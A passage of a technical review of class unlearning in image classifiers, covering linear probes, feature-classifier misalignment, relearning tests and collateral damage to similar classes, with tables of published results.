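| Gradient ascent with retained photographs | 0.00% | 67.09% | 52.00% | 67.20% | 41.40% |
| SVD method | 0.00% | 61.80% | 34.54% | 67.00% | 64.80% |

On CIFAR-10, random relabelling reduced forget accuracy to zero, but a new head trained on the same features correctly classified 92.49% of the forget class, almost as many as with the original features. When the researchers tracked the removal of aeroplanes during training, output accuracy on that class fell to nearly zero within the first few updates, while the probe and nearest-centre scores hardly changed throughout.

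### Why zero is the wrong target

The retrained model never saw the forget class, yet a probe on its features recognised 77.35% of that class's images on CIFAR-10 and 85.20% on CIFAR-100, because features learned from other classes transfer. For example, a network trained to distinguish ships, trucks and birds has features for wings, metal surfaces and open sky, and a probe only needs to combine them to recognise aeroplanes.

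To score zero on the probe, an edit would therefore have to remove much more than the effect of the aeroplane photographs. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling scored about 15 points above the retrained model, and SCRUB scored within three points of it.

The SVD method scored 61.80%, well below the retrained model, possibly because it damaged features that other classes share. Its lower retain accuracy (92.02%, compared with 94.74% for the retrained model) fits that explanation. However, probes on the two models' features did about equally well on the retained classes, at 90.44% and 90.49%, so some of the loss may come from the head rather than the features. These figures are averages over nine classes, so they cannot settle whether the method damaged shared features.

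The CIFAR-100 results show a problem with the probe. The retrained model scored higher than every edited network and even the original. A rule that accepts any edit with a probe score no higher than the retrained model's would therefore accept the original, unedited network, as well as the fine-tuned one, which still classified 53.20% of the forget-class photographs correctly.

One possible reason is that networks fit their training photographs closely. The retained classes then form tighter clusters in training than in testing, while a class the network never saw is equally spread out in both. A probe trained on such features may draw too wide a boundary around the unseen class. The retrained model's accuracy on retained classes did fall with the probe, from 76.01% to 74.09%. The numbers are also noisy because they cover five classes with 100 test photographs each. AUROC would be a better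 measure because it does not depend on where the probe draws the boundary.

The comparison works better when researchers remove many classes at once. For 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, the probe scored 66.08% on the original features and only 30.36% on the retrained ones, while the edited networks scored between 54.68% and 63.82%. For ten CIFAR-100 classes from two groups of related classes, the original model scored 75.90% and the retrained model 60.94%. Removing a whole group also removes the photographs from which the network would have learned similar features. Removing only the Tibetan terrier class would leave 117 other breeds in the training set, so a retrained model's probe score would probably be high.

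Pretraining raises the baseline further. In a vision transformer, the probe scored 98.17% on the original features and 97.71% on the retrained ones, which leaves almost no gap to measure. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and vehicles. The retrained model's forget class was left out only during the later training on CIFAR-10, so its pretraining had very likely included similar objects.

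Baselines from different studies are not interchangeable either. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without one class, the probe score was 45.14% in *Erased, but Not Gone* and 77.35% in the study by Gao and colleagues. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) reported 91.8%. The lowest score came from a probe trained for ten epochs at a low learning rate. A short run favours classes that already form compact clusters, so the score partly measures how quickly a head can learn the class.

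Comparing each edit with the baseline from its own study removes much of this variation. SCRUB's probe score was 46.02% in one study and 74.79% in another, but in both it was within three percentage points of the retrained model's score. A probe can also fit chance patterns in the features, which a second probe trained on shuffled labels would reveal.

### How the head and the features come apart

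Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between outputs and probes to feature-classifier misalignment. In a well-trained network, each row of the head points in nearly the same direction as its class's mean feature vector minus the overall mean. They scaled both vectors to length one and measured the distance between them. After unlearning, the retained classes remained closely aligned, but the forget class's row had turned away from its mean.

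They also derived what gradient ascent should do if the features stay fixed and show perfect neural collapse, with tight clusters and equally spaced means. If μₖ is the mean of the forget class and μᵢ that of a retained class, the new rows are

wₖ = −(1 − γ) μₖ and, up to scale, wᵢ = α μᵢ + β μₖ

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forget class's row now points directly away from its photographs, and the other rows have moved slightly towards them.

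Suppose there are ten classes and the means have length one, so the dot product of any two is −1/9. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, an average forget-class photograph scores −0.8 for its own class and 0.9 × (−1/9) + 0.1 = 0 for every other class, so the network misclassifies it. An average photograph of a retained class scores about 0.89 for its own class and at most 0.09 for any other. Removal appears successful from the outputs, although no feature has changed.

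To test this account, the researchers trained only the head and kept the features fixed. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling reached 0% forget accuracy and 93.39% retain accuracy, slightly better than the 92.93% retain accuracy it reached when the whole network was trained. Fine-tuning improved even more, with forget accuracy falling from 47.67% when all layers were trained to 0% when only the head was.

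Retraining can also cause misalignment, just as it can lower a bias. The stronger evidence of a superficial edit is that the features still cluster the forget class. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-centre score was 80.25% for random relabelling and 47.06% for the retrained model.

The proposed remedy prevents the head from changing independently of the features. At the start of each epoch, the procedure computes the mean features of every class, subtracts the overall mean, scales the results to length one and installs them as the rows of the head. It then freezes the head and trains the rest of the network with an existing unlearning method. Since the forget class's row always comes from the features of its photographs, the network can lower the class's score only by changing the features.

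On CIFAR-10, this reduced UNSIR's probe score from 85.29% to 31.16%, with almost no change in retain accuracy. SCRUB's score fell from 74.79% to 60.68%. Random relabelling's score fell only to 85.71%, and the score for gradient ascent with retained photographs rose slightly, from 67.09% to 68.02%. Gao and colleagues combined the method with five others, and on CIFAR-10 only three of the combinations scored below the retrained model, although they describe the scores as consistently lower. UNSIR's score is 46 points below the retrained model's, which may suit someone removing a capability but is too low for data deletion.

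The remedy also weakens forgetting in the network's outputs. The network still classified 80.70% of the forget-class photographs correctly with random relabelling, and 12.91% with UNSIR. The new head is meant to change the features, so an owner could mask the class afterwards to suppress these answers.

### Where in the network the change happens

*Erased, but Not Gone* compares edited networks with ten retrained ones, whose differences from each other show how much features vary between training runs. On photographs of the forget class, the average CKA between retrained networks was 0.80. The original network scored 0.58 against them, SSD 0.60 and SCRUB 0.52. Every edited network fell outside the range of the retrained networks.

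SCRUB's CKA result is compatible with its probe score, which was within one point of the retrained model's, because the two measure different things. When CKA uses only aeroplane photographs, it compares how two networks arrange aeroplanes relative to one another. It doesn't measure how well either network separates aeroplanes from ships. A low value shows that the edited network differs from the retrained one, but not that it still recognises the class.

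The study also measured how far and in which direction each edit moved the average features. On the forget class, SCRUB moved them in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.93. On the retained classes, SCRUB moved them more than four times as far as retraining did and partly in the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.28. The shifts in two retrained models also matched only moderately on the retained classes, but their cosine was positive, at 0.54.

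Most of the measurable difference is in the last of ResNet-18's four stages. In the first three, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model. Those stages detect patterns that many classes share, so leaving out one class barely changes them.

Habbati and colleagues tested whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. They compared SalUn, which updates a selected half of the weights, with two variants that used the same training labels and number of epochs. One variant updated a random half of the weights, and the other updated all of them. They removed ten classes from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and repeated everything with three random seeds.

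All three versions reached 0% forget accuracy, and their probe scores differed by at most 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 98.0% on the probe and the retrained model scored 91.8%. The weights that SalUn selects are also not very specific to the class. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of weights they share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.397 for two different forget classes and 0.395 for a forget class and the retained photographs. Two random selections of half the weights would have an overlap of about 0.333.

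Habbati and colleagues explain this by noting that gradients are concentrated late in the network. On CIFAR-10, the last two stages and the head accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget class, so any selection of weights would act mainly there. But those layers also contain most of the weights. The last stage and the head alone hold about 75% of the weights and received about 83% of the squared gradient, so the concentration per weight is mild. The researchers also point out that the retained photographs produced a similar pattern, which suggests that it reflects the network's design more than the forget class.

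Their most informative experiment froze the last stage and the head and updated only the earlier layers. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, so these methods do not have to act on the late layers, although they usually do. The result also qualifies the account of misalignment. With the head frozen, the earlier layers must have shifted the features until they no longer matched the head's old row for the forget class. A probe on the shifted features still recognised 96.8% of the forget class, so moving the updates to earlier layers did not remove it. This suggests that a method has to change its training objective as well as which weights it updates.

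### Rebuilding a class from five photographs

A relearning test checks whether a little data or training can restore recognition of the forget class. Retraining only the head on labelled photographs of every class is equivalent to a linear probe. If the retraining uses only retained classes, accuracy on the forget class should stay at zero even when the features separate that class perfectly, so a failure to recover is little evidence that the features have lost it.

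In a prototype test, the researcher averages the network's features for just five photographs of the forget class. New photographs whose features are close to this average are counted as the forget class. Habbati and colleagues recovered 93.2% of the forget class this way after SalUn on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.5% for the retrained model. An untrained network scored 25.5%, which shows how much of the result comes from simple similarities in colour and texture.

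On CIFAR-100, the same test barely separated the models. SalUn and the retrained model both scored 25.5%, and the untrained network scored 22.4%. A linear probe still scored 92.5% on SalUn and 87.4% on the retrained model, so using prototypes alone would have made SalUn appear to match retraining.

When only the early layers could change, the prototype score on CIFAR-100 was 59.0%, but the probe score was almost the same as SalUn's. Updating the late layers spread out the cluster without making the class harder to separate. An edit can therefore get a better score on a prototype test by rearranging the features.

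### Relearning without photographs

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, try to restore a class without any photographs. They assume that someone has the edited network's weights and knows which class the edit removed. For CIFAR-10 the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate random feature vectors and run them through the head, until 500,000 have landed in each retained class.
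2. For each retained class, keep the 500 vectors that the head classifies with the highest confidence, with their labels.
3. Also keep the 500 it classifies with the lowest confidence, and relabel them as the forget class.
4. Freeze the rest of the network and train the head on these vectors.

The reasoning is that low-confidence vectors lie near the boundaries between classes, where a suppressed class may have been. The researchers used a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training, so the procedure avoids photographs only if that set contained none.

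They also ran the prototypical relearning attack of Ha, Park and Yoon, which uses five real photographs to rebuild the forget class's row in the head. The table shows a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the forget class after each test. Bad Teacher trains the network to copy an incompetent teacher on the forget class, and DELETE is a more recent distillation method.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, five photographs | CIFAR-10, no photographs | CIFAR-100, five photographs | CIFAR-100, no photographs |
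|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00% | 10.51% | 32.72% | 39.60% | 46.70% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00% | 4.76% | 31.98% | 26.30% | 33.50% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 1.39% | 33.18% | 47.20% | 75.00% |
| Random relabelling | 12.84% | 41.54% | 71.57% | 58.20% | 81.90% |
| SalUn | 8.41% | 44.35% | 80.92% | 41.10% | 35.70% |
| DELETE | 0.00% | 75.94% | 95.19% | 55.00% | 61.40% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13% | 70.86% | 96.24% | 88.30% | 97.10% |

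The test without photographs often recovered more than the test with five, partly because it sacrifices more accuracy on the retained classes. In the retrained CIFAR-100 model, it lowered retain accuracy from 80.19% to 72.57%, while the prototype attack lowered it only to 78.43%.

Dehghani and colleagues therefore combine the two effects in a relearning score. With accuracies written as fractions, R_f is the rise in forget accuracy and R_r is 1 minus the fall in retain accuracy:

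relearning score = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

The score is high only if the network regains the forget class and keeps the others. Subtracting the retrained model's score for the same class from the edited network's score gives a positive difference when the edited network was easier to restore.

The evidence against DELETE is clear, since it scored at least 0.93 for every CIFAR-10 class and the retrained model never scored above 0.69. The evidence against fine-tuning is much weaker. The study's main results report the largest difference across classes, which for fine-tuning was +0.18, on frogs. Across all ten classes, fine-tuning averaged 0.47 and the retrained model 0.48, and fine-tuning scored higher on only four. The largest of ten differences will usually be positive even when two networks are equally easy to restore.

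The test trains the head to give the forget class's label to anything that it previously classified with low confidence. Photographs of an unfamiliar class are likely to fit that description, which may explain why a retrained model can recognise a third of a class from random vectors alone. Bad Teacher deliberately makes the network uncertain about the forget class, so the edit itself may have made the class easy to find. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence after Bad Teacher was 26% on forget-class photographs that it assigned to retained classes and 96% on retained photographs that it classified correctly. One could check this explanation by testing photographs of a class that the network has never seen. If they also received the forget class's label, the test would be detecting unfamiliar pictures in general.

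The theory behind the test does not settle the question. Dehghani and colleagues prove that one training step on the relabelled vectors raises the forget class's score relative to a retained class if the mean of those vectors has a sufficiently positive dot product with the mean of the real forget-class features. For the retrained model, this dot product was negative for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the test still recovered part of every class. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers found that the size of the dot product did not predict the final score.

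A failed recovery test is not evidence of removal either. After DELETE was used to remove five CIFAR-100 classes together, the procedure without photographs recovered none of them, but five photographs per class restored 39.0% accuracy.

### Does fast relearning prove that knowledge survived?

A network that relearns a class quickly may have kept what it learned from the deleted photographs, or it may have good features for learning new classes. Only a comparison with retrained models can distinguish these explanations. *Erased, but Not Gone* made this comparison by training whole networks on five photographs of the forget class until they recognised 90% of its test photographs.

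| Starting network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not reached |

Most of the retrained models learned the class, so recovery alone doesn't show that a model still held features of the class. Speed alone is also misleading, because SCRUB was by far the fastest but had lost all ability to recognise the retained classes. This happens when a network learns to label every picture an aeroplane, which training on five photographs of a single class encourages.

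SSD and POUR-D, a version of POUR with further training, provide better evidence. Networks edited with these methods recovered in fewer epochs than any retrained model and kept much more of their retain accuracy. Muizz and colleagues' relearning test on UnAct showed a similar gap with much less training. In these cases, the edited networks started closer to recognising the class than networks trained without it.

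They could have been closer because of their features or because of what remained in the head. Dehghani and colleagues tested this by replacing the forget class's row with random numbers before relearning horses. DELETE's forget accuracy after relearning hardly changed, from 94.9% to 95.1%, so its recovery did not depend on the old row. SCRUB and the retrained model had seemed almost equally easy to restore with their original rows, but randomizing the row lowered SCRUB's accuracy from 35.9% to 17.3% and raised the retrained model's from 37.7% to 48.8%. The experiment covers only one class, but it shows that the conclusion from a relearning test can depend on the starting head.

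Slow relearning is equally ambiguous. The network edited with Amnesiac, a form of random relabelling, never recovered the forget class in three attempts, yet a probe recognised 74.68% of the class from its features. The network edited with SSD recovered every time, although its probe score was lower, at 70.24%. An edit can leave a class easy to separate and still make the network hard to train from five photographs. Someone with more photographs could train a new head instead.

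If the aim is to stop others from restoring a capability, the amount of data and training needed to relearn the class matters more than the comparison with a retrained model.

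## Per-class measurements: damage to similar classes such as other dog breeds

Probes and relearning tests measure how much of the forget class survives an edit. Collateral damage should be measured just as closely, class by class. Kodge and colleagues' removal of the Tibetan terrier class shows how large the damage to similar breeds can be.

### How the SVD method protects retained classes

The singular value decomposition (SVD) method edits every convolutional and linear layer. For each layer, it records the input activations for a sample of photographs. On ImageNet, the sample had 500 photographs of the forget class and one photograph from each of the 999 retained classes. SVD turns each group's activations into a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations' total squared size lies along each one. The two lists are called the forget space and the retain space.

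The method then gives each direction an importance between 0 and 1. If p is the direction's share of the total, its importance is

λ = αp / ((α − 1)p + 1)

The setting α can differ between the two spaces, and a larger α brings every importance closer to 1. Let P_f be the matrix that multiplies an activation's component along each forget-space direction by that direction's importance, and let P_r do the same for the retain space. The layer's new weights are

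W′ = W(I − (I − P_r)P_f)

P_f keeps the part of an activation that lies in the forget space, and I − P_r removes the part shared with the retained classes. What is left does not affect the edited layer's output.

This protects widely shared features much better than features that only a few classes share. For their main vision transformer, Kodge and colleagues used α = 10 for the forget space and α = 100 for the retain space. Suppose a direction appears in both lists and carries 10% of the forget class's activations, which gives it an importance of 0.53. If it also carries 10% of the retained activations, its importance there is 0.92, and the edit weakens it by 0.53 × 0.08, or about 4%. Now suppose only five similar breeds use the direction. Even if it carries 10% of their activations, it carries only about 0.05% of the retained total, because those breeds supply five of the 999 photographs.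 Its importance in the retain space is then 0.05, and the edit weakens it by about 50%.

### Removing the Tibetan terrier

Kodge and colleagues removed the Tibetan terrier class from VGG11, an older convolutional network, and from five vision transformers. Accuracy on that class fell to zero in all six networks. For each network, they also measured average accuracy before and after the edit on the five classes it most often confused with the Tibetan terrier. In the transformers' names, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

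| Network | All classes, before | Retained classes, after | Five neighbours, before | Five neighbours, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.61% | 65.29% | 63.6% | 14.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.01% | 78.92% | 80.8% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.83% | 78.61% | 79.6% | 68.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.48% | 83.91% | 69.6% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.48% | 70.25% | 67.6% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L/32 | 75.00% | 73.47% | 79.2% | 54.0% |

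ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the five neighbour classes together have 250. ViT-B/16 classified 202 of them correctly before the edit and 136 afterwards. VGG11 classified 159 correctly before the edit and 36 afterwards.

Retain accuracy barely registers a loss of this kind. In ViT-B/16, five classes lost an average of 26.4 points each, which changes the average over 999 classes by only

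5 × 26.4 / 999 = 0.13 points

Overall accuracy fell by 1.09 points, about eight times the drop that the five neighbours' losses alone would cause, so most of the total loss was in other classes. If the other 994 retained classes shared the remaining loss equally, each lost about one point. If the five neighbours were all dogs and the remaining loss fell only on the other 112 breeds, each of those breeds lost about 8.5 points. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities. They also combine the five neighbours into one figure, so one neighbour may have lost far more than another.

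Retain accuracy cannot even be used to rank the networks by their damage to neighbours. ViT-H/14 and ViT-L/32 lost almost the same amount of retain accuracy, 1.57 and 1.53 points, but the five neighbours lost 44.0 points in ViT-H/14 and 25.2 in ViT-L/32.

The same averaging affects how the method chooses its settings. It tries several values of α and keeps the pair with the highest score, defined as retain accuracy × (1 − forget accuracy), with forget accuracy as a fraction. For ViT-B/16, the neighbours' 26.4-point loss lowers this score by about 0.13, which a 0.17-percentage-point reduction in forget accuracy would offset. The score therefore gives very little weight to damage confined to a handful of breeds.

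### Leaving dogs out of the retained sample

Kodge and colleagues found a similar pattern in a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10. After they removed cats, dogs were the only retained class with fewer correct classifications. They then repeated the removal nine times, each time leaving a different retained class out of the sample that defines the retain space.

When the researchers left dogs out of the sample, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. No other class lost more than 1.7 points when it was left out. Dogs were also the class that the original network most often confused with cats, at 8.0%. Among the other classes, confusion with cats predicted damage poorly. Birds had the next-highest confusion, at 3.1%, but their accuracy rose by 0.2 points when they were left out. Ships had a confusion of only 0.3%, but their accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

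The experiment shows that photographs of a neighbour class can protect it, much as photographs of birds and ships did when Pramanik and colleagues chose channels for removing aeroplanes. It also suggests that the damage on ImageNet may have arisen partly because the sample had only one photograph of each retained class, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10. A single photograph of a Lhasa apso cannot show the breed's range of poses and coats. Adding photographs of the neighbour breeds to the sample would be an easy way to test this explanation.

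### Damage compared with which model?

Kodge and colleagues had no retrained ImageNet models, so all the losses in the table are relative to the original network. Without such models, nobody knows how accurately a network trained without Tibetan terriers would classify the same five breeds.

Retraining without a class could raise or lower accuracy on similar classes. The network loses photographs that may have helped it learn about coats and muzzles, but it also loses a competing label. Kodge and colleagues illustrate the second effect with a toy problem in which four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square. A small network classified 95.60% of test points correctly, and retraining it without one cluster raised this to 97.33%. Most of the gain should be in the two clusters next to the empty corner, since their points can no longer be mistaken for the removed cluster.

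On real photographs, the two effects roughly cancel on average. Averaged over ten forget classes, a ResNet-18's retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.89% before removal and 94.81% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it was 76.64% before and 76.81% after. Like the ImageNet averages, these could hide a change in a single neighbour class.

The choice of baseline can turn the same result into damage or no damage. The following made-up accuracies for the Lhasa apso show how.

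| Original | Retrained | Edited | Loss against original | Loss against retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | 74% | 74% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 0 | −6 |
| 80% | 84% | 54% | 26 | 30 |

In the first row, the edited network looks undamaged, but the breed should have become easier to recognise. In the second, the edit has had only the effect that deleting the photographs would have had. In the third, the network has kept some benefit from the deleted photographs, which is a failure only if the goal is data deletion. Only the last row shows serious damage by both standards. Users will notice losses relative to the original, whatever the cause, so a study should report both comparisons.

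Accuracy on Lhasa apsos also doesn't count the other dogs that the network mislabels as Lhasa apsos. Retraining produces such errors too. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained networks classified most cars as trucks, about 75% of beavers as shrews, and about 75% of handwritten eights as threes.

Suppose a network correctly labels 40 of 50 Lhasa apsos and also gives that label to 30 of 50 Tibetan terriers. Its accuracy on Lhasa apsos is still 80%, but only 40 of the 70 photographs with that label show Lhasa apsos. Someone who relies on the label would see this as damage. A network retrained without Tibetan terriers would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the edit may have worked perfectly when judged against retraining.

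### Why damage concentrates near the forget class

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses the retrained model as its baseline. It defines localized collateral forgetting as damage that retraining would have avoided and that falls mainly on images similar to the deleted ones. In one experiment, Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier, using either gradient ascent or random relabelling. With both methods, digits with features closer to those of the 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining.

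They derive this pattern in simplified models. For gradient ascent, they use linear regression, which predicts a number θ · x from the features x of an example. Suppose that we delete one example, x_f, and take T steps of size η that raise its squared error. Each step moves the weights θ along x_f. The error on the deleted example therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 2η‖x_f‖² per step, and the prediction for a retained example x_q shifts in proportion to the dot product x_q · x_f. With many training examples, the expected squared error on x_q exceeds the retrained model's by approximately

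(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

and σ² is the variance of the noise in the training data.

If all feature vectors have length one, the dot product is the cosine similarity. Ten steps of size 0.05 give c = 2.54. The excess error is then 1.63σ² for an example with a similarity of 0.8, but only 0.025σ² for one with a similarity of 0.1. An example eight times as similar has 64 times the excess error. Taking 20 steps instead of ten multiplies every excess error by about 13, which helps explain why gradient ascent so easily ruins a network.

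In this theorem, the original and retrained models are almost the same because deleting one example out of many hardly changes the regression. Deleting every photograph of a class changes the model much more, so the formula describes the pattern of damage better than its size.

For random relabelling, Dolgova and Stich analyse a linear classifier with two labels and at least as many features as training examples. The procedure repeatedly assigns random labels to the deleted examples and trains on them. A retained training example feels the effect through its projection onto the space that the deleted examples span. With one deleted example and no weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks all weights), its score differs from the retrained model's by

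(x_q · x_f / ‖x_f‖²) × (change in the deleted example's score)

If relabelling lowers the deleted example's score from 5 to 1, the score of a retained example with a similarity of 0.8 falls by 3.2, and that of one with a similarity of 0.1 falls by 0.4. With many deleted examples, the drop depends on how much of the retained example's feature vector some combination of their feature vectors can reproduce. Combining the features of hundreds of photographs of one breed could probably reproduce much of a similar breed's features.

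### Why further training may not repair the damage

Many methods train on the retained photographs during or after the removal, but this may not repair the damage to similar classes. Dolgova and Stich prove that such training can restore the scores of all the retained training examples and still leave new examples with the wrong scores.

A two-feature example shows how. Let r = (1, 0) be a retained training photograph with a target score of 5, and let f = (0.6, 0.8) be a deleted one. A model retrained on r alone learns the weights (5, 0) and gives f a score of 3, only because f resembles r. Random relabelling pushes the score of f towards 0, where both labels are equally likely. If training also keeps the score of r at 5, the weights become (5, −3.75).

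A new test photograph, q = (0.8, 0.4), is halfway between r and f. The retrained model gives it a score of 4 and the edited model gives it 2.5. Both models give r exactly 5, so a check on the retained training photographs would find no damage.

The error comes from the target of 0 for the deleted photograph. If the target had been 3, the score the retrained model gives, the two models would have agreed on every photograph. Random labels therefore do harm even when a method also trains on all the retained data. The proof covers only linear classifiers with fixed features. Deep networks' features change during training, so for them the proof offers a plausible mechanism but not a guarantee.

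### Deleting half the couches

Dolgova and Stich tested these predictions on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, a convolutional network. They deleted half of the 500 training photographs of couches. The network should still recognise couches afterwards, so this differs from removing a whole class. But the remaining couches are the closest possible neighbours of the deleted ones, and the researchers could compare the results with retrained models. Influence unlearning, one of the methods tested, estimates how the weights would change without the deleted photographs and makes that change directly.

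| Model | All retained training photographs | Remaining training couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Random relabelling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

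Influence unlearning misclassified a quarter of the couches it should have kept, even though it is only 0.3 points below retraining in the first column. The 250 couches are such a small part of the 49,750 retained photographs that losing 25 points on them lowers the average by just 0.13 points, the same as for the five dog breeds in ViT-B/16.

The researchers grouped all photographs by their similarity to the deleted couches. The gap between the existing methods and retraining was widest among the most similar photographs, in both the training and test sets.

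### Local Teacher Distillation

The last row of the table is the remedy that Dolgova and Stich propose. Their theory suggests training the network to give each deleted photograph the probabilities that a retrained model would give it. Those are unavailable without retraining, so Local Teacher Distillation estimates them with a much smaller network:

1. Average the original network's features over the deleted photographs, and find the retained training photographs with the most similar features (1,000 of them in the couch experiment).
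2. Train a small network, the teacher, on these photographs with their correct labels.
3. Run the deleted photographs through the teacher, and keep its three highest probabilities for each, rescaled to add up to 1.
4. Train the original network to reproduce these probabilities on the deleted photographs and the correct labels on all retained photographs.

The whole procedure took 226 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. The researchers chose the number of similar photographs without using a retrained model. They took one gradient ascent step on a copy of the original network and checked how similar a photograph had to be before accuracy fell sharply. The same method could help find a dog breed's neighbours before anyone edits the network.

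On training photographs, the method came much closer to retraining than its competitors did. But on test photographs of couches, its accuracy was 6.6 points below the retrained model's, while random relabelling was within one point. The researchers repeated the experiment with oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks, and each time accuracy on the class's test photographs was 5 to 13 points below the retrained model's. Since test photographs show how a classifier will do in use, the method has reduced localized damage but not eliminated it.

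The edited model also did poorly when the researchers deleted 90% of the couches. It recognised 75.6% of the 50 remaining couch photographs in the training set, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. The fine-tuned model recognised 92.0% of them, but it also recognised 60.2% of the deleted couches, compared with 17.2% for the retrained model.

With a teacher trained on 1,000 random photographs, the edited network recognised only 20.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. This is limited evidence that the teacher must be trained on similar photographs. A random set of 1,000 would contain only about five couches, so the teacher almost never used that label. The comparison may mainly show that a teacher has to be trained on couches to recognise them. In full class removal, no teacher would be trained on the forget class, and the choice of training photographs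 would determine whether it labelled a Tibetan terrier as a Lhasa apso or a carton. Dolgova and Stich tested their remedy only on partial deletion.

When the teacher was built on the original network's frozen features, the edited network still recognised 99.4% of the deleted couches, because those features had been trained on the couch photographs and already separated them well. The teacher therefore has to learn its own features from the retained photographs.

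### Entanglement between forget and retained classes

Researchers call forget and retained data entangled when they share features. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), split data into forget and retained sets with low, medium and high overlap in the original network's features. Every unlearning method they tested did worse when the overlap was high. But changing the split also changes which images the method has to forget, and some images may be harder to forget for other reasons.

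Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changing the model. They trained six small language models, not image classifiers, on Wikipedia. Their training procedure confines much of what a model learns about biology to a small group of weights, and they varied the share of training steps that used it from 0% to 100%. They then removed biology knowledge from each model with three methods.

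Under two of the methods, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much on unrelated topics as the ordinary model did at the same level of forgetting. Under the third, the ordinary model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most disentangled models, a difference within the margin of error. Losses were larger on topics close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than on unrelated ones. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the entanglement, but this is the most direct evidence so far that shared structure causes collateral damage. It also suggests that the damage depends partly on how the model was trained, not only on how similar the subjects are.

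Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tried to develop an editing method that spares similar images. They divided the retained data into an adjacent set, which resembles the forget set, and a remote set containing everything else. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, a ResNet-18 sorted photographs into 20 broad classes such as "fish". The forget set was aquarium fish, the adjacent set was the other four kinds of fish, and the remote set was the remaining 95 kinds of image. A successful edit had to stop the network from labelling aquarium fish as "fish" while still applying that label to the other four kinds.

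The method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set constant. This usually hurts performance on the adjacent set, so the second stage trains on that set. It subtracts from each update the components that would change the loss on the forget set or the remote set, so that the training doesn't undo the removal.

The network can relearn a forgotten photograph even if the average forget loss stays constant. For example, if two photographs each have a loss of 4, the losses can change to 0 and 8. The average is still 4, but the network now classifies one of the photographs correctly again. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after the change, pair them in order, and take the root of the average squared difference, which is 4 in this example.

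The table shows test accuracy for aquarium fish and for a second experiment, which removed dogs from the broad class "mammals" in a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes | Dogs | Other mammals | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% | 89.38% | 94.95% | 93.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.33% | 77.83% | 83.89% | 88.33% | 93.65% | 89.19% |
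| SCRUB | 7.00% | 54.75% | 75.42% | 7.22% | 81.97% | 88.29% |
| SalUn | 3.00% | 34.90% | 71.78% | 5.67% | 55.81% | 73.00% |
| DELETE | 0.67% | 2.83% | 82.09% | 0.00% | 37.33% | 89.64% |
| Two-stage method | 2.33% | 78.17% | 81.10% | 3.11% | 91.27% | 88.88% |

Checking only the remote classes would miss the damage done by DELETE, which kept 82.09% accuracy on them but stopped recognising nearly all fish. The two-stage method lost less than two points of accuracy on other fish. It lost about four points on the remote classes in both experiments, but fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by about as much in the dog experiment, so further training may explain some of that loss.

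These results do not measure damage relative to retraining. A network that had never seen aquarium fish would probably still label many of them as fish, because it would have learned the class from the other four kinds. Cheng and colleagues chose instead to minimize accuracy on the forget set, a goal that suits removing a capability better than deleting data.

### Is some of the loss unavoidable?

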